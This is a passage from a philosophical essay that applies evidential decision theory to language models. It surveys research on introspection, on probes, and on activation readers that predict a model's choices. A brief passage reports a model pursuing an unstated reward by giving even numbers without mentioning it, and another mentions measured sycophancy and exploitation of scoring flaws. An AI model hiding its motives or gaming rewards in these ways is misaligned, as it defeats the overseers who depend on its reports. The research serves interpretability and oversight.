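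Isaacs and Levinstein also appeal to a theorem of I. J. Good, which implies that an agent should expect to choose at least as well after conditioning her probabilities on the truth about her situation as before. But the theorem assumes that her acts are independent of the states she is uncertain about, and the smoking case and Newcomb's problem are disputed because they violate that assumption. Isaacs and Levinstein answer that the conditional probabilities are more accurate, and that more accurate probabilities can't be worse to act on. An evidential agent who would pay not to learn what is in Newcomb's opaque box already rejects the second claim.

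The amendment can also make an act impossible to evaluate. If Susan is certain that she follows the theory, D may imply which act she will choose, and the value of the other act is then undefined in evidential theory. D describes only her probabilities, utilities and options. If the lesion also makes people smoke by weakening their self-control, as in the earlier example with a second route, her probability of cancer given D is 0.35 higher if she smokes than if she abstains, so she should still abstain according to the amended evidential theory.

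## What language models can report about their own states

Researchers can check a language model's reports about itself more directly than a person's, because they can record and change the states that the reports describe. A language model is a program that continues a text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its *weights* are numbers, often billions of them, that are set during training and stay the same from one conversation to the next. Its *activations* are the numbers it calculates, layer by layer, as it processes a particular text. The last layer produces its *output probabilities*, the chances of each possible next token. A disposition would be a feature of the weights, and a momentary urge would have to show up in the activations.

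A report is introspective only if it depends on the state it describes. A model can make true statements about its own states without examining them, because its training text contains descriptions of language models and many human accounts of human motives. The statement "I prefer the safer option" may therefore be a guess about what a language model would prefer.

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets four criteria for an introspective report:

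1. *Accuracy*: the description of the state is true.
2. *Grounding*: the description causally depends on the state, so a different state would have led to a different description.
3. *Internality*: this influence doesn't run through the model's earlier output. A model that has written about bread five times, and infers from its own text that it is preoccupied with bread, fails this test.
4. *Metacognitive representation*: the model registers a fact about its state before putting it into words.

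To illustrate the fourth criterion, Lindsey imagines asking a model what it is thinking about while stimulating neurons that make it say "love". It might answer "I am thinking about love" only because "love" was the most likely next word. Lindsey's experiments provide at most indirect evidence that models meet this criterion.

The tickle defence requires only that a report be accurate. The other criteria matter because an ungrounded report may become inaccurate when something unusual, such as a lesion, changes the state it describes.

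### Predicting one's own behaviour

A model has privileged access to its states if it knows things about them that an observer with the same outward evidence could not know. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, tested for this by asking models to predict features of their own answers, such as the second character or whether they would pick the more wealth-seeking option. The models had to reply without reasoning in writing first. Their predictions were little better than always guessing the most common answer, until the researchers *fine-tuned* them (trained them further) on 30,000 examples of their own behaviour. The researchers also fine-tuned a second model on the first model's behaviour and compared the two on new tasks.

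Llama 3.1 70B then predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5 percent of the time, while GPT-4o, a more capable model, predicted Llama's correctly only 31.8 percent of the time. GPT-4o also predicted its own behaviour more accurately than Llama did, at 49.4 percent compared with 36.6 percent. With more data, GPT-4o's accuracy about Llama levelled off at about 35 percent, still below Llama's accuracy about itself.

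Binder and colleagues then changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from another model, with no new examples of self-prediction. Its predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4 percent of the time and its old behaviour 21.7 percent of the time, so the predictions had changed at least partly in line with the behaviour.

Binder and colleagues suggest that a model does this by *self-simulation*. When asked for the second character of its continuation of "Near the summits of Mount", it might compute "Fuji" and then pick out the "u". This would explain why the models failed on longer outputs, such as the main character's name in a story they would write. If so, the result has limited implications for the tickle defence, because self-simulation gives a model information about what it will do, but not about which disposition leads it to do so.

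The advantage also disappears in other tests. When Binder and colleagues asked whether Llama would be swayed by hints or by follow-up questions such as "Are you sure?", Llama was right about itself 74.5 percent of the time and GPT-4o was right about Llama 76.5 percent of the time. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) similarly compares two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. Their predictions improved greatly after they were trained on claims about how a model would behave if its prompt were different, but each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself.

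Song and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, argue that a process counts as introspection only if it is more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation. They tested models on their sampling *temperature*, a setting that controls how randomly the next token is picked. A model wrote a sentence and judged whether its temperature had been high or low, but it did no better than other models judging the same sentence. This is weak evidence against introspection in general, because the temperature is applied after the model has computed its probabilities. The model's activations can reflect the temperature only through the words already picked.

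*Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which Song and colleagues found that a model's judgements about language matched its own output probabilities no better than they matched those of other models. This result is harder to dismiss, because output probabilities are the model's own.

The dispute over privileged access matters less to the tickle defence than to the study of introspection. In Bluecomb, anyone can see the colour of the agent's eyes, and knowing it still screens off her act. An observer who knew *more* about the agent than she does would undermine the defence. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compares several ways of predicting how models behave on nine measures, including sycophancy and the exploitation of flaws in a scoring system. Models' answers to abstract questions about themselves barely tracked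 behaviour, scoring 0.04 on average. Predictions based on the average behaviour of other models scored 0.53. A Newcomb predictor with records of how similar models had behaved could know a good deal that a model's description of itself leaves out.

### Detecting an injected concept

Lindsey's main experiment tests grounding by changing the state the model has to report. To find a pattern of activations for a word such as "bread", he recorded a model's activations when it read "Tell me about bread" and subtracted its average activations for other words. He added this pattern, or *concept vector*, to the model's activations while asking whether it detected an injected thought and what it was about. The text of the question didn't reveal whether he had injected anything.

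Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two models that did best, detected and named the concept in about 20 percent of trials at the best layer and strength. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the word. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one. The injections didn't make it more likely to answer "yes" to unrelated questions, so they had not simply made it agreeable. In another test, the prompt invited it to talk about any concept if it detected nothing, so it could mention the word without claiming a detection, and it still succeeded in 18 percent of trials.

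The model still failed in most trials. In one trial with the "ocean" vector, it answered, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." The injection influenced the model's wording, but the model didn't report it. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the set-up, just 2 of 50 answers suggested introspection. He also warns that details in successful reports, such as descriptions of how the thought feels, may be made up.

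Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to testing for knowledge of an intention. He inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's side of a conversation and then asked whether it had meant to say that. The model normally called the word an accident. When he also injected the "bread" vector into its activations from before the word appeared, it tended to say the word was intended. Lindsey concludes that the model uses its earlier activations to determine whether an output was its own. But this check can be fooled, much as people in the choice-blindness experiments defended a photograph they hadn't chosen. It also takes place only after the act.

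How often a model reports an injection depends heavily on how willing it is to make such reports. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into an earlier part of a conversation with a Qwen model. By default, the model reported only 0.3 percent of the injections. After it read a document arguing that AI systems can introspect, it reported 39.9 percent, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. Even when the model denied an injection, its intermediate layers showed signs of detection that faded in the final layers.

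Macar and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, traced how detection works in Google's Gemma 3 27B. Many features in the layers just after the injection, which they call "evidence carriers", respond weakly to different kinds of disturbance. Together these features suppress later "gate" features, which otherwise promote the answer "no". When the researchers reset the most important gates to their values without an injection, detection fell from 39.5 to 10.1 percent. Naming the concept relies on largely separate mechanisms in later layers, so a model can detect a disturbance without identifying it.

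The ability to detect injections came from a late stage of training. Before that stage, Gemma claimed to detect an injection in about 40 percent of trials, whether or not there was one. In another model, OLMo, the ability appeared when developers trained the model on pairs of better and worse answers. Macar and colleagues also removed the direction in Gemma's activations that makes it refuse requests. This raised the detection rate from 10.8 to 63.8 percent and the false alarm rate from zero to 7.3 percent. A model's denial that it has some state may therefore reflect a habit of denying such states.

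Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, gave models a task that is easier to score. They injected a concept at one of ten places in a text, or nowhere, and the model had to give the place or answer "none" with its first token. Three models found the right place in 54, 44 and 66 percent of trials on average, compared with 10 percent for random guessing among the places. When nothing was injected, they correctly answered "none" 89, 63 and 88 percent of the time. These rates probably overstate the models' general ability, because the researchers kept only the 300 concepts that each model had located best in earlier trials.

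### Accurate reports without introspection

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that none of this establishes introspection in a strong sense, which they say requires both privileged access and *second-order computation*, in which the model represents something about its own representations. A simple rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever the activations became unusually large would detect many injections without representing any state as its own.

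Singh and colleagues first challenge experiments in which models learn to label sentences according to their own activations. In one, experimenters sort sentences by how strongly they activate a certain direction inside the model, show the model some sorted examples, and ask it to sort new ones. Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the input words alone, and these did at least as well as the models. In a related task, about whether a model relies on a fact it has learned or on a false claim in its prompt, Gemma 3 27B labelled its own tendency to favour the fact with 48 percent accuracy. A classifier given only the names of the entities reached 57 percent. When the researchers made the labels unrelated to the meaning of the sentences, the models' accuracy fell almost to what they would get by always giving the more common label.

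This removes the reason for thinking that the models used their activations, though it doesn't prove that they ignored them. Similarly, an agent could guess that she has an urge on the grounds that most people in her situation have one.

The second target is concept injection. In Lindsey's experiment, every trial with an injection is also a trial in which something is unusual, so a correct answer doesn't show whether the model detected the injection or just that something was unusual. Singh and colleagues added a "gaslight" condition, in which the prompt pushes the model towards a concept without any change to its activations. Four models often called these trials injections, even when instructed to distinguish the two. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models detect anomalies in general.

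Zou and colleagues reply that detecting an anomaly counts as introspection by Lindsey's criteria if the report depends on an internal change and isn't a direct translation of that change into words. Both sides can be right, since they use different definitions. But under either definition, anomaly detection is of little use to the smoker. If the lesion has given her an urge for as long as she can remember, the urge is part of her normal state, and a mechanism that responds to unusual states would miss it.

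In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied both naturally arising and injected states. They trained small models to report simple internal quantities, such as the activation of a single neuron. After ordinary training, the reports correlated strongly with the real values on new text. When the researchers replaced the values while the models were running, the reports mostly stopped tracking the value for neurons in the later layers, although for some in the early layers the correlation was still as high as 0.86.

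The models had apparently learned to predict the neuron's usual value from other signals, a shortcut that Tang and colleagues call *causal bypass*:

```
report  ←  text  →  internal state
```

A report that a model infers from the text is accurate as long as the text determines the model's state in the usual way. It fails when something else changes the state, as the lesion does to the smoker's urges. A person who infers her urges from her circumstances would describe the same urges with or without the lesion.

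Tang and colleagues reduced the problem by replacing the neuron's value at random during training and rewarding the model for reporting the replacement. The reports then followed artificial changes far better, stayed accurate for natural values, and held up better on unfamiliar kinds of text. But the ability didn't carry over to neurons or layers the model hadn't practised on, so each neuron needed its own training. It is also unclear how to apply the method to a motive, because nobody knows exactly which activations to replace.

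### Reporting what a choice depends on

A metatickle describes an agent's beliefs and desires, so the most relevant experiments ask models what matters in their decisions. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini new preferences and asked them to describe those preferences. The researchers invented 100 decision-makers who each faced one kind of choice, such as Macbeth, who was always choosing a flat to buy. The options differed in five attributes, such as ceiling height, and each attribute had a random weight between −100 and 100. The researchers fine-tuned the models on 50 choices by each character but never showed the models the weights.

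They then used a new set of choices to estimate the weights each model was using. In separate conversations, they asked each model to consider a decision as Macbeth and to report only how heavily it was weighting each attribute. The model couldn't infer the weights from its own choices, because it hadn't made any in that conversation. The table shows how closely the reported weights correlated with the estimated ones.

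| | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Reports by the original model, which had not learned the preferences | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Reports by the model that had learned them | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| The same, after training on accurate reports about other characters | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The original models' results show that common sense did not help in guessing the weights. Training on accurate reports also improved the models' descriptions of preferences they already had. For characters whose choices they had never seen, the correlations rose from 0.46 to 0.71 and from 0.40 to 0.70. The highest correlation Plunkett and colleagues know of for people is about 0.80.

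This is the best evidence so far that a model can report something like a desire. Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that it is introspection, because the fine-tuning could have taught the models both to act on the preferences and to describe them, without the description depending on the weights used in choosing. The report and the choice would then be connected only through a shared cause, like the blood test for the lesion and smoking. The models were also choosing on behalf of characters, and a system that can describe a character's preferences may not be able to describe its own aims.

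Language models do less well when they explain a choice they have just made. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, had models choose between two drugs, policies or pieces of software, each described by four attributes, and then name the attribute that mattered most. The researchers used earlier choices to build a statistical model of how much each attribute counted, and it predicted 80.4 percent of new choices. In 61.0 percent of cases, the language model named the attribute that the statistical model identified as most important.

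Some of the mismatches were near ties. Where one attribute clearly counted most, the statistical model and the language model disagreed only 11 percent of the time, and the language models almost never named an irrelevant attribute such as the symmetry of the packaging. But some mismatches were more serious. In 314 cases where the two disagreed, Freedman and Toni removed one attribute at a time from the description. Removing the attribute the statistical model picked out changed the choice 59.2 percent of the time, compared with 36.0 percent for the attribute the language model named.

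A model's reported feelings about outcomes are also an uncertain guide to its utilities. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), ten models rated how they would feel about winning or losing money and also made choices involving money. When they rated outcomes one at a time, most gave gains more weight than losses, but their choices largely lacked this asymmetry. The ratings may still reflect how the models value outcomes, since the asymmetry disappeared when the models could compare outcomes. The asymmetry may also come from training that rewards positive language, or from the positive slant of human writing. An agent who calculated expected values from such ratings could be using utilities that don't guide her choices.

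### The reports and the four conditions

Most of the states in these experiments can't provide a reading that meets the four conditions (coverage, accuracy, timing and leaving each act possible). A "bread" vector gives a model no reason to prefer one option to another, so a model that detects it hasn't detected a motive. A model that correctly predicts its own answer knows its act rather than its motive. Only the attribute weights resemble the utilities in a metatickle.

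The smoker had to be right about her urge about 98 times in 100. We can compare this with a correlation by asking how often a report would have the right *sign*, for example whether Macbeth wants high ceilings or low ones. If weights and reports both followed a bell curve, a correlation of 0.54 would give the right sign about 68 percent of the time, and 0.75 would give it about 77 percent of the time. Reaching the smoker's 97.6 percent would require a correlation of about 0.997. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, since most sign errors would concern weights near zero, which hardly affect a choice, but the models still fall far short of the accuracy the smoker needed.

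Detecting a state only rarely would help little, even without false alarms. Suppose a smoker noticed her urge as often as Opus 4.1 named an injected concept, one time in five, and never imagined an urge she didn't have. The correlation between smoking and cancer would disappear when she noticed the urge, but when she noticed nothing, the gap in cancer probability between smoking and abstaining would be 0.446, almost the same as the 0.448 with no introspection.

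The timing is more favourable to screening off in two of the experiments. Plunkett's models reported their weights without having chosen, and Binder's predicted answers they had not yet given. But the reports and the choices came from separate conversations, so each model chose without seeing its report. The experiments don't establish that what a model could have reported affected the probabilities it used in choosing. Freedman and Toni's models named their reasons only after choosing, which was too late to screen off the act.

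It is harder to establish that a model's reports cover everything that influences its choices. Plunkett and colleagues selected the five attributes themselves and asked only about those, but other things can influence a choice too. When Freedman and Toni presented the same problem with the attributes or options in a different order, or asked again without changes, two answers agreed only about 73 percent of the time. Some of that variation is chance, but a predictor who knew how a model responds to option order could have an advantage that the model's report of its attribute weights would not remove.

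More accurate reports would eventually conflict with the last condition. The characters in Plunkett's experiment always choose the option with the higher weighted total. A model that followed the same rule and knew its weights exactly could calculate its choice in advance, which would rule out the other option. At the accuracy measured so far, both options remain possible, but the choice is still evidence about the weights.

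## Reading a model's states from outside and returning the result before it chooses

The smoker could also learn about her urge from an outside instrument, such as a brain scanner, and a language model is much easier to scan than a brain. If researchers could read a model's motive and tell the model before it chose, its poor introspection would no longer matter.

### Reading a choice before the reasoning starts

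A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property from a model's activations. They record the activations at one layer for many texts, label each text according to whether it has the property, and find the weighting of the activations that best separates the two groups. A common kind of probe turns the weighted sum into a probability:

P(property) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …))

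Here the x's are the activations and the w's are the weights that the probe learns.

The property can be a choice that the model hasn't made yet. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied two small *reasoning models*, which write out a chain of reasoning before they act. Each model received requests and a list of software tools, such as a weather service, and either called a tool or didn't. A probe was used to predict whether the model would call a tool from its activations just before the first word of reasoning. Such probes are usually scored by *AUC*, the chance that the probe gives a higher probability to a random example that has the property than to a random one that lacks it, so guessing scores 0.5. The AUC was above 0.90 for all four combinations of the two models and two sets of requests, and above 0.95 for three. The predictions got worse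 soon after the reasoning began and were nearly perfect by its end. The early prediction agreed with the one at the end more than 80 percent of the time.

To test whether the probe had found a cause of the choice, Esakkiraja and colleagues took the average difference between activations that preceded tool calls and those that didn't, then added it to or subtracted it from the model's activations. At the strongest settings, this reversed between 11 and 79 percent of choices, depending on the model and the requests. Doing the same with an unrelated direction reversed none. The written reasoning often justified the new choice. For example, one model had a volume control but no tool for playing music, and it normally declined a request to play a children's song. After the change to its activations, its written reasoning concluded that it should set the volume to 100.

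How early a probe can read a model's choice depends on how much the model needs to reason. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) tested five small models on four kinds of yes-or-no question. Probes applied before any reasoning predicted the model's final answer with an AUC above 0.9 in 14 of the 20 combinations of model and question type. The exceptions were one model's answers about sports and every model's answers to logic puzzles, where the AUC was between 0.69 and 0.88. Reasoning also improved accuracy most on the logic puzzles. One model's accuracy rose from 65 to 90 percent, so that model could hardly have settled all its answers beforehand.

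In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. A probe that read a single token's activations failed to predict the final answer, so they used one that combines the activations of all the tokens so far. On fairly easy multiple-choice questions, this probe could predict the answer with high accuracy from the start of the reasoning. On graduate-level science questions, it began near chance and improved as the reasoning went on. In 215 of 522 responses to the easier questions, its confidence in DeepSeek-R1's answer was at least 90 percent at every step. In other responses, the predicted answer changed along the way. On a question about Python, for instance, the probe favoured the answer that was right for an old version until the reasoning turned to the difference between versions.

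### What a successful probe has read

A probe that predicts a model's answer may have picked up something other than a decision. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) point out in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* that a model reasoning about several candidate answers has to write their names, and that just before it writes a name, its activations must contain the information needed to produce it. A probe could therefore appear to read the final answer when it has read only the next word.

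They tested this on artificial puzzles with several candidate answers. They took the activations from just before the model named a wrong candidate, when it hadn't yet named the right one. They then trained one probe to predict the candidate it was about to name and another to predict its final answer. For Qwen3.5-4B, the first probe was right 96.6 percent of the time and the second 22.1 percent, compared with 18.6 percent for guessing. The final answer became easy to read only when the model was about to write it. The probe was right 18.2 percent of the time sixteen tokens before the conclusion named the answer, and 85.7 percent of the time one token before.

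A further test by Han and colleagues gave the opposite result. In Qwen3-8B, which reasoned at length about general-knowledge questions, a probe could read the final answer much more easily than the next candidate. The model, the questions and the type of probe had all changed, so they couldn't tell which change was responsible. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) likewise urge care in drawing conclusions from finding information in a network.

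The tickle defence raises a further problem because it concerns dispositions, which make two agents act differently in the same situation. All these probes compared different questions put to the same model. If a user asks for a song and the only tool is a volume control, anyone who reads the request can guess that the model won't call a tool, and a probe may be detecting the same fact. Repeating one prompt to the same model wouldn't help, because its activations before the first sampled token, and so the probe's reading, are the same every time apart from small computational differences. Testing whether a reading captures a disposition would require comparing models with different weights on the same prompt.

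A high AUC does not by itself make a reading suitable for screening off. A probe could predict choices better than the smoker's urge predicts her smoking and still miss a way the common cause affects the act.

### Models that describe activations

A probe measures only the property its trainers chose. *Activation Oracles* (2025) gave the name *activation oracles* to language models trained to answer, in ordinary language, any question about another model's activations. The oracle is usually a further-trained copy of the model under study. While the oracle processes a question such as "What is the secret word?", software rescales the other model's activations and adds them to the oracle's own.

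A standard test uses models trained to give hints about a secret word but never to write it. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, ran this test on four oracles, which named the word correctly in between 17 and 65 percent of samples. The oracles' stated confidence did not predict whether they were right. For example, one gave 100 percent confidence both when it correctly named "blue" and when it gave a wrong answer. Asking the same question twenty times and counting how often the answer recurred predicted correctness much better. Scoring each word on a list of possible answers was also a much better predictor and raised accuracy, but it requires the questioner to know the possible answers in advance.

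An oracle can also be right without having read anything about the other model's state. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) took earlier tests in which a describing model had to supply facts, such as a country's currency, from another model's activations, and gave the same questions to an ordinary language model that saw only the original text. With one family of models, both methods were right 64 percent of the time on average. With another, the describing model was right 61 percent of the time and the one that saw only the text 68 percent. When the describing model knew facts that the other model didn't, it tended to report its own knowledge. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes how an oracle can also reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and answer from that. Conversely, an oracle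 may be unable to put into words something that an activation does represent. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) studies oracles with blind spots of this kind for particular concepts.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two models together, one to describe an activation in words and the other to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, so it favours descriptions that preserve what was in the activation. The reconstructions captured 60 to 80 percent of the variation in the activations.

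One test used a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". Before Claude Opus 4.6 began the second line, the descriptions of its activations included "rabbit", the word that would end that line. The researchers then changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout the description, along with related words, and used the reconstructing model to turn the edit into a change in activations. The second line ended with the new rhyme about half the time.

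Another of their tests comes closer to reading a motive. The prompt asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but its instructions implied that even numbers would earn a reward. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The descriptions did mention the reward, and presented both odd and even answers as still possible. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and applied the corresponding change to the model, it gave odd numbers much more often. The model seems to have had a belief about rewards that affected its choice and that outsiders could read beforehand. However, the descriptions also contain false claims about the text at a substantial rate, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise relying on their general themes more than their details.

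### What the reader learns and what the model learns

In all these studies, only the researchers received the readings. Evidential theory uses the agent's own probabilities, so a reading the model never receives can't screen off anything for it, just as a scan doesn't help the smoker if the neurologist never shares the result.

It can even make matters worse, because someone who can read a coming choice can act as Newcomb's predictor. A probe with an AUC of 0.95 would be right about 88 percent of the time if the two choices were equally common and its scores for each followed a bell curve of the same width. That is close to the 90 percent accuracy of the predictor used earlier, and far above the 50.05 percent above which an evidential agent takes one box. If the predictor fills the box according to the probe and the model knows this, taking one box is worth $880,000 to the model and taking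 both is worth $121,000.

If someone tells the model what the probe found, and the contents of the box depend only on the probe's output, the model knows whether the million is there. Its choice gives it no further information, and taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more on either theory. Sharing the reading with the model therefore removes the correlation that the reading created when only the predictor had it.

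### Scores returned over fifty turns

Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, gave a model readings of its own states. They adapted a neuroscience technique in which a person watches a signal, such as a circle that grows when a certain pattern appears in her brain activity, and learns to make the circle grow without knowing what the pattern is.

In their version, a language model had to repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns and try to maximise a score. After each turn, it received a score from 0 to 100, based on a probe's estimate of, for example, how positive its activations were as it produced the sentence. Because the sentence never changed, the model could raise this score only by changing its internal state. In a second condition, the score was 100 minus that number, so the model had to make its activations less positive to raise it. In a third, the scores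 were random.

The researchers tested four models, using probes for positive sentiment, moral acceptability and truth at five depths in each. They compared the first two conditions at the last turn, looking at both the probe's output and what the model said about the sentence. Of 120 comparisons, 45 showed a statistically significant difference in the expected direction, and all the effects were small. For sentiment, 24 of 40 comparisons were significant, but only 8 of 40 were for truth.

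The experiment tests whether models can control a state, but it provides little evidence about whether a returned reading screens off an act. The model never learned what the score measured, so it couldn't infer from a score of 80 that its activations were positive. The model also had no upcoming choice for the reading to be about. The probes were right 73.1 percent of the time on average, well below the 97.6 percent that the smoker needed.

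For the sentiment sentences at the middle layer, the probe's output rose over the 50 turns in all three conditions, including the one with random scores. The continuing exchange changed the state that the probe was reading, regardless of the scores. A reading returned as text becomes part of the input, which affects the model's next state.

### Output probabilities

Reading a model's output probabilities requires no probe, because the software can print them. Suppose a model chooses with a single token, "A" or "B", and assigns probability p to A. The software then makes a random draw that selects A with probability p.

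```
weights, prompt  →  activations  →  output probabilities  →  token  ←  random draw
```

Let C be anything upstream of the output probabilities, such as a feature of the weights that makes the model inclined towards A. Once p is fixed, C makes no further difference to the token:

P(A | p and C) = p = P(A | p)

As in Eells's derivation, the independence works in both directions:

P(C | A and p) = P(C | p)

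The same holds for an outcome S elsewhere, such as a forecast or another model's choice. Once p is known, which token appears depends only on the random draw. If the draw is independent of S and of everything upstream, the token is no evidence about S:

P(S | A and p) = P(S | p)

Unlike Eells's argument, this one doesn't assume that the model is rational or that the common cause works through beliefs and desires. If the order in which the options appear affects the choice, as Freedman and Toni's results suggest, that influence also has to pass through p. Coverage was the hardest condition to establish for introspective reports, but here it follows from how the machine works.

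Two copies of a model provide an illustration. Suppose that both copies give act A the same probability, which is either 0.9 or 0.1, and that the two values are equally likely. Each copy makes its own random draw. Before I know the value, the probability that I do A is 0.5, where "I" am one of the copies. The probability that both of us do A is half of 0.9 × 0.9 plus half of 0.1 × 0.1, which is 0.41. So

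P(copy does A | I do A) = 0.41 / 0.5 = 0.82

If I don't do A, the corresponding figure is half of 0.1 × 0.9 plus half of 0.9 × 0.1, divided by 0.5:

P(copy does A | I don't do A) = 0.09 / 0.5 = 0.18

Once I know that the probability of A is 0.9, the copy does A with that probability whatever I do. The calculation is the same as for the coin of unknown bias, because a model that samples its choice is in effect such a coin.

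We can apply this to the duplicate prisoner's dilemma, with A standing for cooperation. The copies no longer match perfectly, because each makes its own draw.

| What the model knows | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting |
|---|---|---|
| Only that p is 0.9 or 0.1 | $820,000 | $181,000 |
| p is 0.9 | $900,000 | $901,000 |
| p is 0.1 | $100,000 | $101,000 |

An evidential model that doesn't know p cooperates, and one that knows p defects, whichever value it has.

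The calculation also shows how precisely the model must know p. If m is the average value of p given what the model knows, and Var(p) is the variance that remains, the gap between the two conditional probabilities is

gap = Var(p) / (m(1 − m))

In the example, the gap is 0.16 / 0.25 = 0.64, which is 0.82 − 0.18. With these payoffs, the model defects when the gap is below 0.001. If it learns p rounded to the nearest tenth, gets 0.9, and considers every value from 0.85 to 0.95 equally likely, the gap is about 0.009 and it still cooperates. Software can report p far more precisely than to the nearest hundredth, but even that rounding reduces the gap to about 0.0001, so the model defects.

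The argument works only if the two copies' random draws are independent. If both copies use the same random numbers, as they may if the software starts them from the same seed, they always choose alike, and knowing that p is 0.9 removes none of the correlation. Knowing p also doesn't remove the correlation between the model's act and the prediction of someone who can foresee the draws. The argument also requires that the model has not learned of a common effect of its act and the outcome, such as the letter in the XOR blackmail problem.

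### Telling the model changes the model

Although the software can report p exactly, the model can't have this number in time to use it. The output probabilities exist only when the calculation behind the choice is complete. To use p, the model has to run again with p in its prompt, and that run produces new output probabilities:

```
first run:    prompt                →  p
second run:   prompt + value of p   →  p′
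```

The researchers' reading of p was exact when they took it, but the act now depends on p′, and the model has been told only p. Suppose that two kinds of model both give A a probability of 0.9 in the first run. When told this figure, one kind stays at 0.9 and the other, which is disposed to go against predictions, drops to 0.1. If the two kinds are equally common and each model's copy gets the same message, the figures are again 0.82 and 0.18.

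The researchers could look for a probability that is still accurate after the model has read it. Let f(q) be the model's probability of A when the prompt says that this probability is q. They need a q for which f(q) = q. If f has no jumps between q = 0 and q = 1, at least one such q exists, because f(q) is at or above q when q = 0 and at or below q when q = 1, so the two must be equal somewhere. The researchers could find one by trying different values on a separate copy of the model. If the model then reads an accurate q, the original argument applies again.

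If the model's response is abrupt, there may be no number that stays true once announced. A model that drops to 0.1 whenever the announced number is 0.5 or more, and rises to 0.9 otherwise, makes every announcement false. A model that follows evidential theory has a more stable response in the prisoner's dilemma, because defecting is worth $1,000 more whatever q it accepts as the copy's chance of cooperating. Only a low announcement can therefore stay true, and the more reliably the model follows its theory, the closer that number is to zero.

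### Sampling without randomness

The argument also depends on the sampling temperature. For two options, a temperature of t turns a probability p into

p^(1/t) / (p^(1/t) + (1 − p)^(1/t))

At a temperature of 1, a probability of 0.9 stays the same. At 0.7, the setting that Cox and colleagues used, it becomes 0.96, and at 0.5 it becomes 0.988. A reading should report the adjusted probability, because the model uses it to sample its choice.

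At a temperature of zero, the model always picks the more probable token. If it reads an accurate report of its final output probabilities, it knows its act, and evidential theory cannot assign a value to the other option. Without the report, identical copies with identical prompts choose alike, so the correlation is complete. The reading therefore cannot remove the correlation while leaving both acts possible. The argument still holds formally at low temperatures above zero, but the less likely act becomes so rare that its value may depend on whatever unusual event produced it.

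### Reasoning after the reading

The argument so far covers a choice made in one token. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens first, and its weights affect each of them. The probabilities for the first token screen off the weights from the first token only. The second token depends on the weights again, and so does every later one:

```
weights  →  reading  →  first token  →  …  →  final choice
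weights  →  …  →  final choice
```

A reading taken before the model reasons therefore misses any effect that its disposition has on the choice through the reasoning, just as the smoker's urge didn't capture the lesion's effect on self-control. Experiments on early readings suggest that this second route matters. In Esakkiraja and colleagues' data, the probe's early and late predictions disagreed in up to a fifth of cases. On the hard science questions that Boppana and colleagues used, there was little to read at the start.

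In principle, the overall chance that the model ends up choosing A, counting every chain of reasoning it might write, would serve the same purpose as p. Researchers can't read this chance off the first token's probabilities, but they can estimate it by running the model many times. Suppose the model begins with no idea of this chance and then learns the results of n trial runs. By the formula above, the remaining gap is 1 / (n + 3). Getting the gap below 0.1, which was enough for the smoker, takes eight runs, while making it small enough for the prisoner's dilemma with these payoffs takes about a thousand.

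Telling the model the results changes its prompt, so the trial runs that produce this number have to include the announcement. The number also describes the model only before it reasons. Halfway through, two sets of weights that had the same overall chance at the start may respond differently to the model's partial reasoning. The model's choice can then be evidence of which weights it has, until the last step, when the current output probabilities again screen off the weights from the choice.

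### A motive or a decision?

Eells wanted the agent to know the beliefs and desires behind her choice. A model's output probabilities come after those beliefs and desires have had their effect. A model that gives A a probability of 0.9 has arguably already decided on A, and the one time in ten that B appears is a slip. If so, the output-probability argument is closer to Jeffrey's account of ratifiable acts than to Eells's defence. Given the decision, the act provides no further evidence about the copy, but the decision itself still may.

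The difference affects what evidential theory recommends. Suppose that we treat the choice of p as the act, and that the copy always has the same p. The value to the model is then

V(p) = 1,000,000p + 1,000(1 − p)

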